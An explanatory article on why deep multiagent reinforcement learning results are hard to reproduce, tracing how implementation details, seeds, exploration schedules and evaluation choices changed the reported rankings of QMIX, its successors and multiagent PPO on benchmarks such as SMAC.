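# Why deep multiagent reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce

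## What a multiagent learning result is and what it means to reproduce one

Deep multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each using a neural network to choose its actions. Researchers develop its methods mostly on games, but have also tried them on traffic lights, vehicle fleets and energy use. A persistent problem in the field is that results often change when a second group repeats a published experiment. Some of the causes affect all deep reinforcement learning, while others arise only when several agents learn together.

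### How a single agent learns

At each time step the agent receives an observation, which may show all of the environment or only part of it, and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. The rule that maps observations to actions is the agent's policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one game, for instance), with later rewards usually counting for less:

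$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Most methods also use value functions, which estimate how good a situation is. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines the two standard ones. The state value is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy from there. The action value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Value-based methods learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two, with an actor network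 that holds the policy and a critic network that estimates values to evaluate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy, is a popular actor-critic method.

In Q-learning, the best-known value-based rule, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$. It then moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a small way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. This target contains the agent's own estimates, and the agent's behaviour determines which states it visits and learns from. An early error can therefore grow during training, even with one agent and a fixed environment.

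### What changes when several agents learn at once

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment, and they are learning too. Take a soldier in a battle game that has learned to advance because its teammates advance with it. Once the teammates learn to retreat, the same action in the same situation gets the soldier killed. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put this formally. The probability of reaching the next state depends on the policies of all $N$ agents, so that in general

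$$P(s' \mid s, a, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) \neq P(s' \mid s, a, \pi_1', \ldots, \pi_N')$$

as soon as any one policy changes. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that this probability stays fixed. The change also spoils a standard aid to stability, the replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse: the stored experience describes teammates who no longer behave that way.

Cooperative tasks often give the whole team one reward, which makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed. In Spread, for example, agents share a reward for covering a set of landmarks without colliding. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) describes this reward as a penalty that grows with the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, plus a penalty of 1 for each collision. If one agent moves closer to its landmark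 while another moves the same distance away from its own, the reward does not change, so the first agent gets no sign that it did well.

The number of possible joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. In one battle, a team of five marines fights six. Each marine on the team has 12 possible actions: four directions of movement, stopping, a null action for dead units, and an attack on each of the six enemies. The team therefore has up to $12^5 = 248{,}832$ joint actions per step. With 27 marines against 30, the maximum is about $10^{42}$.

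Adding agents also makes learning signals noisier. Lowe and colleagues proved this for a toy case in which each of $N$ agents picks one of two actions at random and the team earns a reward only if all the actions match. The probability that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so it halves with each added agent. Real tasks rarely have such a strict reward, but the example helps explain why a team of ten can need far more data than a team of two.

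### Common training arrangements

In parameter sharing, all agents use one network, which receives each agent's identity as an extra input so that agents can still behave differently. Samvelyan and colleagues shared parameters to speed up learning.

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training algorithm can use information about the whole game, but each trained agent acts only on its own observations. Lowe and colleagues gave the critic every agent's observations and actions, because the environment is stationary once all the actions are known. QMIX, a widely used cooperative method, combines the agents' separate action values into one team value.

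An on-policy method such as PPO learns from games that its current policy has just played and then discards them. An off-policy method can also learn from games that older policies played, which reduces the simulation needed but means training on outdated data. QMIX is off-policy. In the SMAC experiments, it trained on batches of 32 episodes drawn from a buffer of the latest 5,000.

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Population training keeps many different agents and matches them against one another. This takes more computation, but it guards against a problem Lowe and colleagues noted in competitive settings, where a policy can fit its current opponents so closely that it fails when they change strategy.

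### The benchmarks

SMAC is the most used cooperative benchmark. Its original version has 14 battle scenarios, called maps, in which StarCraft II's built-in script controls the enemy. Each unit can see only a limited distance, and all agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory. Some maps require a particular trick. On one, three ranged units must retreat from five melee units while shooting at them, for at least 100 steps.

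By 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle on most SMAC maps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the step number and their own identity, and found just four maps where these agents could not learn a good policy at all. Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units and starting positions in every episode.

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), which researchers usually trace to Lowe and colleagues, is much simpler. Its agents are particles that move among landmarks on a two-dimensional plane. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) used four of its tasks: Spread; a chase in which three predators hunt a faster prey; a contest of two agents against a third; and a game in which an immobile speaker must tell a listener where to go. Both benchmarks remain in use; *MASTARS* (November 2026)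 tests its method on MPE and SMAC.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who all win or lose together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark because players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team must build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can inform one another only through hints, each of which uses one of eight tokens, and through what their other moves imply. Three failed plays end the game with a score of zero. Much of the earlier research scored such a game by the cards played before the failure, so the same game could earn 0 points in one paper and 15 in another. Bard and colleagues also separated play among partners who trained together from play in teams of strangers. They found that learned policies that did reasonably well with their training partners were unreliable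 with strangers.

### What a paper reports

The typical result is a learning curve, a graph of performance against the number of environment steps in training. For SMAC, performance is the win rate. Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps, switched off random exploration and played 32 evaluation episodes, so each measured win rate can only change in steps of about three percentage points. They repeated each training run with five random seeds (numbers that fix a run's pseudo-random choices, such as the initial network weights) and plotted the median and the 25th to 75th percentile range. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card of the time. Five runs on all 14 maps took 560 to 1,120 hours of graphics card time for each method, which explains why researchers rarely run more.

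Many papers report less than this. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 cooperative MARL papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often they evaluated or on how many episodes. The number of runs followed no clear standard, and papers usually tested on only a few of the available maps.

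### Three meanings of reproduction

A researcher trying to reproduce such a result may have any of three goals. The most modest is to rerun the original code with the original settings. The code includes every implementation detail, meaning every choice that affects the score but is not part of the method as the paper describes it, so little besides the seed and the hardware can differ. An exact match still takes work because randomness enters a training program in several places, which *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines one at a time.

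Reimplementing the method from the paper is much harder, and it usually fails if success means matching the published scores. Small details are easy to miss. An early beta of the SMAC code trained the networks once every eight episodes, while the later release trained them after every episode. Anyone who copies the beta's setting by mistake gives the method an eighth of the updates. When Gorsane and colleagues collected published scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in the 75 papers they studied, the scores differed wildly on several maps. On one map, MMM2, differences in benchmark version and training length explained part of the spread. Scores still disagreed after the researchers matched both, along with every other detail the papers mentioned, so the remaining differences must come from details the papers left out or from chance.

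The third goal is to reach the same ranking of methods under new conditions, such as other maps or another group's tuning. It matters most scientifically because papers usually claim that one method beats another. Gorsane and colleagues showed how fragile a ranking can be by reanalyzing the public data of Samvelyan and colleagues, which covers five runs of each of four methods on 14 maps. Using all the maps, they confirmed the original finding that QMIX performed best. Then they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common mix in the literature. QMIX no longer beat VDN, an older method that simply adds up the agents' action values, and VDN learned from less data. They chose the six maps to make a point, so their result shows that map selection can change a ranking, but not how often it does so in practice.

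### Where the concern came from

Research on single agents raised the problem first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested several standard algorithms on simulated robots, including TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed and keeping the same code and hyperparameters (the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate). They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test over the whole of training found a statistically significant difference between them (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

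Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the groups will differ widely by luck. The experiment therefore shows that such a gap can occur but gives little evidence of how often. It was still alarming because researchers commonly used so few runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) pointed out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and that some averaged only their best runs.

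Henderson and colleagues also compared three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. On HalfCheetah, after two million steps, the average returns over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher using TRPO as a baseline could make a new method look strong or weak by choosing which implementation to download.

In *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) extended the concern about reproducibility to multiagent research. They listed reproducibility, hyperparameter tuning and the need for computing power among the field's practical challenges, and asked for fuller reporting. They drew partly on a study by Tucker and colleagues, who had traced the gains in several published single-agent papers to bugs in the code. They also observed that most multiagent papers gave no information about processors, memory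 or running time, and that very few reported negative results. They expected the reproducibility problems of single-agent research to recur with more agents, but this was mostly extrapolation, as they had little multiagent data to test it. Gorsane and colleagues published their 75-paper count, with its conflicting QMIX scores, four years later.

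## How code details changed the ranking of QMIX and its successors

After QMIX appeared in 2018, a series of papers proposed successors that scored higher on SMAC. Each successor changed the mathematics of the method, and its inventors credited that change for the gain. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) then showed that QMIX could match or beat the successors' scores when only its code details were changed.

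### How QMIX works

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX in full. Each agent has a network that takes the agent's current observation and last action and outputs a value $Q_a(\tau^a, u^a)$ for every available action $u^a$, where $\tau^a$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. A recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, because an agent that observes only part of the battlefield needs to remember what it saw earlier. The agents usually share one network.

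During training, QMIX's mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into a single team value, $Q_{tot}$. VDN just adds the values together. The mixing network can combine them in more complicated ways, and the combination can change with the situation because small networks called hypernetworks produce the mixing network's weights from the full state of the game.

An absolute-value operation keeps all of these weights at zero or above. As a result, the team value never falls when one agent's value rises:

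$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

Under this monotonicity condition, a higher value for one agent can never lower the team value, so the agents can find the best joint action by each picking their own best action separately. The condition also makes training practical. In the battle of five marines against six, the program needs to check only 60 separate action values instead of 248,832 joint actions.

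To learn, the program draws a batch of past episodes from the replay buffer and compares $Q_{tot}$ at each step with a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_{tot}(\tau', u', s'; \theta^-)$$

Here $r$ is the team reward, $\tau'$ and $s'$ are the histories and state at the next step, and $u'$ ranges over the joint actions. $\theta^-$ is an older copy of all the network weights, which the program refreshes only occasionally so that the target does not shift with every update. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and $y$. The error passes back through the mixing network into each agent's network, so no agent needs its own reward. After training, the agents choose actions using only their own networks.

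Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues treat some parts of this design as essential, such as the mixing network and the target. They call other parts implementation details, including how agents explore and the choice to play one full episode before each update.

### Why later methods relaxed the condition

The monotonicity condition prevents QMIX from representing some games. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first action, the team earns 8. If only one does, the team loses 12. Any other pair earns 0. The first action is therefore an agent's best choice when its partner also picks it and its worst choice otherwise. A monotonic mixing network cannot represent this because it must rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. In the paper's example, QMIX values the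 best pair at −12 and picks a pair worth 0.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues present these wrong values as the best monotonic fit to the game, but in a game this small another monotonic function fits better. The wrong values are off by 20 on one pair of actions, a squared error of 400. A monotonic function that gives 8 to the best pair and −6 to all the others has a total squared error of 288. The researchers' argument holds for larger games. With a fourth action for each agent, the totals become 400 and 518, so the wrong values fit better.

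Their remedy, Weighted QMIX (WQMIX), keeps the monotonic mixing network but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that are unlikely to be the best. It also trains a second, unrestricted network to supply the targets. They tested it on a chase game with eight predators and a penalty of 2 whenever a predator tried to catch the prey alone. WQMIX solved the task, while QMIX never earned a positive reward.

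Among the other successors, Qatten computes the mixing weights with an attention mechanism, which learns how much each agent matters in each state. *QPLEX* (2020) splits each action value into the value of the situation and the advantage of the action, and imposes monotonicity only on the advantages. In theory, this lets it represent every team value for which the agents' individual best choices together form the best joint choice. It still failed the chase game with the penalty when Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues tried it. LICA, an actor-critic method, drops the monotonicity condition.

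According to Hu and colleagues, all of these methods outscored QMIX on SMAC in the papers that introduced them. But QPLEX and another method, DOP, beat QMIX in their own papers and lost to it in a third paper. The implementations also differed in ways unrelated to monotonicity. In the earlier settings that Hu and colleagues list, QPLEX had a mixing network of about 476,000 parameters and played one game at a time, while QMIX had 41,000 parameters and played eight games in parallel.

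### Six details and what each one did

Hu and colleagues trained QMIX on SMAC for up to 10 million environment steps, with five runs per setting and eight parallel games. They then varied its implementation details and usually showed the effect on one or two hard maps.

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. QMIX and most of its successors used RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam does the same and adds momentum, a running average of the gradients. On corridor, where six units face 24 weaker ones in a narrow passage, switching to Adam raised the win rate by 100 percentage points. Hu and colleagues explain that parallel games deliver new data quickly and that Adam learns fast enough to use it. Learning speed may matter more when several agents learn at once, because data go out of date as teammates change, but the experiment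 does not isolate that effect.

**Eligibility traces.** QMIX's standard target uses one real reward and then relies on the networks' own estimate of everything after it. Early in training that estimate is poor. Eligibility traces mix in targets that use two, three or more real rewards before turning to the estimate:

$$G^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G^{(n)}$$

Here $G^{(n)}$ is the target with $n$ real rewards. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary QMIX target. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the value Hu and colleagues chose for most maps, the target contains 2.5 real rewards on average, and at 0.9 it contains 10. Moderate values sped up learning, while 0.9 harmed it. Longer targets are particularly risky in multiagent training because the stored rewards depend on what the teammates did at the time, and correcting for their old behaviour is difficult.

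People can easily mistake such a detail for a theoretical advance. An earlier method, SMIX(λ), gave QMIX this kind of target, and its inventors claimed that it could represent more team values than QMIX. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues pointed out that SMIX(λ) also restricts its weights to be non-negative, so it can represent exactly the same team values as QMIX.

Single-agent methods usually keep a very large replay buffer, but QMIX learned more stably with a buffer of 5,000 episodes than with one of 20,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to experience going out of date faster when several agents learn.

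Running more games in parallel produces data faster, but if the program updates the networks once per round of games, it makes fewer updates from the same number of environment steps. With the number of steps fixed, running fewer parallel games gave better final scores, but training took longer and was less stable. Differences in score between a method that runs one game and a method that runs eight may therefore partly reflect how often each updates its networks. Hu and colleagues do not tie this effect to the number of agents.

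**Network width.** Widening the layers from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate by 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, in which eight agents fight nine enemies. Widening the agents' recurrent layers helped more than widening the mixing network, possibly because all eight agents share one network, though the study did not test this. Successors that add parameters along with new mathematics may therefore score higher partly because they are larger.

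**Exploration schedule.** During training, each agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, which falls from 1 to 0.05 over a set number of steps. On 6h_vs_8z, where six ranged units fight eight melee units, lengthening this decline from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 percentage points. The same change added 23 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but lengthening the decline to one million steps made training collapse. Training is sensitive to the schedule when there are several learners because their random actions compound. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, all six agents follow their learned choices at once only 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$), so the team rarely tries out coordinated play.

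Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues had already found that this setting could decide which method won. When they extended exploration from 50,000 steps to one million, WQMIX beat every other method on two of the easier maps they tested, because QMIX used its limited capacity to fit the many bad joint actions. On corridor, the same long schedule made QMIX the only method to win any games. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, longer exploration helped none of the methods they tested, but Hu and colleagues gained 23 points from a smaller change, using a different optimiser and version of StarCraft.

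### Scores before and after tuning

Hu and colleagues next tuned the details separately for each map. QMIX's median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z. These results required a network width of 256 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and $\lambda = 0.3$ on 6h_vs_8z. On the easy maps, QMIX was already at or near 100%.

The weak starting point combined RMSProp with eight parallel games, and earlier work had reported that QMIX did badly under parallel training. The published pseudocode for QMIX runs one game at a time, so part of the improvement came from correcting a problem that the parallel set-up had caused. But Samvelyan and colleagues had also found QMIX at 0% on these three maps, so the parallel set-up was not the only cause of the poor results.

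The final scores are probably somewhat too high as well. Hu and colleagues report the best median that each setting reached, and they chose the settings on the same maps they report. With the usual 32 evaluation episodes, a team that truly wins 85% of its games will often score 79% or 91%, so taking the highest of many evaluations adds several points. These biases could not turn 0% into 93%, but they matter for differences of two or three points, the size of most gaps in their comparison of methods.

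### The comparison with equalised details

For that comparison, Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX and its rivals in the same way. They searched over optimisers, learning rates, batch and buffer sizes, values of $\lambda$ and exploration schedules on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and picked one general set of values for each method. They also shrank QPLEX's mixing network to 152,000 parameters, then trained every method for 10 million steps with eight parallel games on nine hard SMAC maps and a predator-prey game.

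QMIX had the highest average, 94.9%. The four other value-based methods scored between 90.5% and 92.7%. The right-hand column below gives the average over the SMAC maps, excluding 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

| Method | How it limits the team value | Average reported by Hu and colleagues | Average on the other eight SMAC maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sum of the agents' values | 91.2% | 96.4% |
| QMIX | Monotonic mixing | 94.9% | 96.8% |
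| Qatten | Monotonic mixing with attention | 92.7% | 96.5% |
| QPLEX | Monotonic in the advantages only | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| WQMIX | Monotonic, with an unrestricted second network | 90.5% | 94.0% |

Almost all of QMIX's lead over VDN and Qatten comes from the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where QMIX won 75% of its games, Qatten 62% and VDN 43%. Hu and colleagues had tuned the methods on this map and one other. Without it, the three methods are within half a point of one another. Qatten's reported average leaves out the predator-prey game, on which QMIX scored the maximum.

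The comparison was less equal for WQMIX than it looks. Hu and colleagues gave VDN and WQMIX the settings they had found for QMIX, because the best settings for the value-based methods turned out to be similar. But WQMIX has a network that QMIX lacks, and Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues had found that a small change to that network's architecture greatly improved WQMIX's score on corridor. Tuning WQMIX separately might have closed the gap of two to three points.

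The comparison still overturned the earlier ranking. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) list QPLEX with win rates of 0% on corridor and 1.5% on 6h_vs_8z. When Hu and colleagues gave every algorithm the same implementation details, QPLEX reached 96% and 78%. Better code helped the successors as well as QMIX, and once all of them used it, the successors' reported advantage over QMIX disappeared.

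### Three sets of scores for the same method

Yu and colleagues also trained and tuned QMIX as a baseline for MAPPO. They allowed it the same maximum of 10 million steps and reported very different scores on some of the maps.

| Map | Hu and colleagues, before tuning | Hu and colleagues, common settings | Hu and colleagues, tuned per map | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 84.4% |
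| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 75% | 93% | 82.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 84% | 93% | 9.4% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% | 39.1% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |

Some of the difference comes from how the two groups scored their runs. Yu and colleagues took the median of each run's last ten evaluations and then the median over six runs, which is stricter than taking the best median of five. But no scoring rule explains the gap between 84% and 9.4%. Bad luck with seeds is also an unlikely explanation, because Yu and colleagues' six runs on 6h_vs_8z had a standard deviation of only 2 points.

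The settings are a better explanation for the gap between the two groups' QMIX results. Both groups used Adam and a buffer of 5,000 episodes, but Yu and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ after 50,000 steps. Hu and colleagues lowered it over 500,000 steps on 6h_vs_8z, an exception to their common settings. Yu and colleagues also used batches of 32 episodes, while Hu and colleagues used 128. Yu and colleagues tuned learning rates, target updates, activation functions and initial weights, but not the exploration schedule, the network width or $\lambda$. When they gave the mixing network all the agents' observations as extra input, QMIX's win rate rose from 9.4% to 39.8% on 6h_vs_8z and fell slightly on corridor.

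Training length also affects scores. When trained for the shorter length used in an earlier paper, Yu and colleagues' QMIX scored 64.1% on the corridor map, 20 points below its final result.

These choices affected what readers could conclude about other methods. In the same study, MAPPO scored 88.3% on 6h_vs_8z, which is far above a QMIX score of 9.4% but close to the 84% or 93% that Hu and colleagues reported for QMIX. A detail can also affect two programs differently. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues found that QMIX won no games on corridor without a long exploration schedule, yet Yu and colleagues reached 84.4% with a short one.

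### What the study shows about monotonicity

From their comparison, Hu and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that scores fall as the monotonicity condition gets looser. They support it with the ranking, from best to worst, of QMIX, QPLEX, WQMIX and LICA. VDN does not fit this pattern, because it has the strictest condition but finished below QMIX and QPLEX. LICA's average of 29.2% is also hard to interpret, because LICA learns differently from the value-based methods, and because Hu and colleagues cut its critic from about 29.7 million parameters to 389,000 and its training from 64 million steps to 10 million. Its low score may be due more to these cuts than to its lack of a monotonicity condition.

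A better test in the same paper changes only the monotonicity condition. Hu and colleagues ran two actor-critic methods, VMIX and their own RIIT, with and without it. Separate policy networks choose the actions in these methods, so they work either way, and deleting the absolute-value operation removes the condition. On the maps tested, both methods learned more slowly without monotonicity, and RIIT also did so in a predator-prey game. Hu and colleagues reason that requiring non-negative weights halves the range of each weight, leaving a smaller space to search.

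This advantage depends on the task. In SMAC, most of the reward comes from damage and kills, which divide naturally among the agents that caused them, so a monotonic team value can describe the game well. Hu and colleagues make this point and say that the successors may suit other tasks better. Benchmarks like SMAC cannot show how much QMIX loses when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time. Hu and colleagues' own predator-prey game requires two predators to catch the prey together, but their description mentions no penalty for a lone attempt, and every value-based method they tested scored 39 or 40. They also showed in the small payoff game that a task's designer can sometimes remove the difficulty. QMIX found the best pair of actions when they used a version with a top reward of 12 and replaced the −12 penalty with −0.5.

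### Later work

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supported QMIX's critics by finding that splitting a team value into individual values can fail when a task has many separate good solutions. The smallest example is in *Weighted QMIX*, where two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Two different monotonic functions fit this game equally well, each valuing one of the good pairs at 1 and every other pair at one third, so even perfect training could end in either. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) again argued for tuned QMIX in a blog version of the 2021 paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, and still named monotonicity as a key reason for its performance.

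Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), a separate group, ran the most direct later test in *Beyond Monotonicity*. They first removed the monotonicity condition from QMIX and changed nothing else. This version did very poorly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which agrees with the 2021 finding. Without monotonicity, the agents' separate best choices may not form the best joint action, so the maximum in the QMIX target is no longer reliable. They then replaced that maximum with the value of the action the team actually took next, combined with eligibility traces. They also added an exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

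With both changes, the unrestricted method beat QMIX on corridor, 3s_vs_5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and on three football tasks. On 5m_vs_6m and MMM2 it learned more slowly than QMIX but matched it by the end. Neither change consistently improved ordinary QMIX, which makes it less likely that the changes alone explain the result. The paper also proves, only for games with a single decision, that when agents mostly follow their current best choices, training moves away from solutions in which those choices do not together form the best joint action.

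The strength of their QMIX baseline is less certain. Hu, Cui and colleagues write that QMIX struggled on the harder tasks, but their maps include corridor, where tuned QMIX reached 100% in the 2021 study. They ran each method five times. Their results show that an unrestricted method can compete on SMAC, but not that it would beat QMIX after equal tuning.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the tuning problem by studying an "ideal QMIX", which always reaches the monotonic function with the smallest error. It idealises WQMIX and a later method, ResQ, in the same way. This isolates each method's mathematical limits, but leaves out the optimiser and the other settings that decided the scores on corridor and 6h_vs_8z.

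## How code details decide the performance of multiagent PPO

PPO is the main alternative to QMIX and its successors in cooperative research. Many multiagent researchers avoided it because they believed an on-policy method would need far too much data. Versions of PPO later matched or beat QMIX on SMAC, and details of the code contributed much to these results.

### The clipped objective

PPO updates the policy network several times on each batch of games. The further the policy moves from the one that played the games, the less useful the batch becomes, which is why PPO limits the movement. For each action $a_t$ taken after observation $o_t$, the program divides the action's new probability by its old one:

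$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Training then maximises the batch average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to QMIX's exploration rate.) Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy chose an action 10% of the time. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only up to 12%, and if it is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%. When an earlier update has moved the probability the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct it.

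IPPO and MAPPO both apply this objective to each agent separately. They differ in that IPPO's critic receives only the agent's own observations, while MAPPO's critic also receives information about the whole game. Neither method needs its critic after training.

Clipping each agent's probability ratio separately still allows a larger change in the team's joint policy. If six agents each raise the probability of their action by 20%, the probability of that joint action nearly triples ($1.2^6 \approx 2.99$).

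### What researchers found with a single agent

PPO's inventors designed it as a simpler replacement for TRPO, which explicitly limits how far each update moves the policy. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's higher scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards by a running measure of their spread, starts the networks from specially scaled weights, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training.

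*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* tested every combination of only four code additions to PPO because computing power was limited. Reward scaling, weight initialisation and the learning-rate schedule each had a large effect, and PPO needed them to reach its best scores. The paper then compared PPO and TRPO with and without the additions on three simulated robots, averaging each result over at least 80 agents.

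| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Full PPO beats plain TRPO, the usual comparison, by 501, 470 and 220 points. Without the additions, PPO scores 56 points lower than plain TRPO on Walker2d and 99 and 88 points higher on the other two tasks. TRPO with the additions beats full PPO on Humanoid, but this result is less clear-cut because Engstrom and colleagues searched over the additions for TRPO and took PPO's from the existing code.

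They also explained why clipping may matter less than is often thought. At the start of each round of updates every ratio equals 1, so the first step is the same with or without clipping, and its size depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. On Humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit. A version of PPO without clipping, with its additions tuned, beat the plain clipped version on all three tasks.

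Two years earlier, *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) had traced a line of reported progress to code. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the return to make the learning signal less noisy. The baseline usually depends only on the state, but several groups proposed baselines that also depend on the action. They reported faster learning and attributed it to lower noise without added bias. Tucker and colleagues measured the noise and found that the new baselines, when learned by a network, reduced it no more than the usual kind.

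Code details explained the reported gains. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled one term of the update but not the term that corrects for bias, so it didn't match the formula in the paper. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both terms, Q-Prop did no better than TRPO over ten runs on two robot tasks. Another group had reported reducing noise by up to six orders of magnitude, but its value network was poorly fitted, and adding an ordinary baseline to the same code helped about as much as its method.

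Most of these code details were choices. Only the code for a method called LAX contained bugs, two of them critical, and LAX lost its advantage on the robot tasks once they were fixed. The other programs often learned faster, but they did so by accepting some bias in exchange for less noise.

### Five factors in multiagent PPO

Yu and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to multiagent PPO (MAPPO). They trained it on particle games, 23 SMAC maps, Hanabi and football, using a desktop computer with one graphics card, and then examined five factors they had found especially influential. They varied each factor separately on maps they considered representative, so the results show large effects but give less evidence about how the factors interact.

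As a team improves, the returns that its critic must predict can change drastically. MAPPO addresses this with value normalisation. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns, trains the critic on the standardised values, and converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale before computing advantages. In the particle game Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0, MAPPO needed this step to perform well. On several SMAC maps, it raised the final score or made runs more consistent, and it never hurt performance.

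The second factor is what the value network receives. Yu and colleagues compared four kinds of global input:

- All agents' observations joined together. This input grows with the number of agents and worked poorly, especially on maps with many units.
- The global state that SMAC supplies. It describes every unit on the map but leaves out facts specific to one agent, such as its identity, its available actions and its distance to each enemy. It did better, but fell behind on the harder maps.
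- The supplied state plus the agent's own observation. This performed well, although much of the information appears twice.
- The same combination with the duplicates removed. This performed as well or better, but the gain over the previous input appeared on only a few maps.

Dead agents cause a related problem. SMAC blanks their observations, but the critic still receives the global state. Agents are dead in only about 20% of steps, so the critic trains on few such inputs and estimates their values poorly. These errors spread into the advantages for steps when the agent was alive. Yu and colleagues replaced a dead agent's entire critic input with zeros and the agent's ID, which clearly worked better than either keeping the global state or discarding the steps after death.

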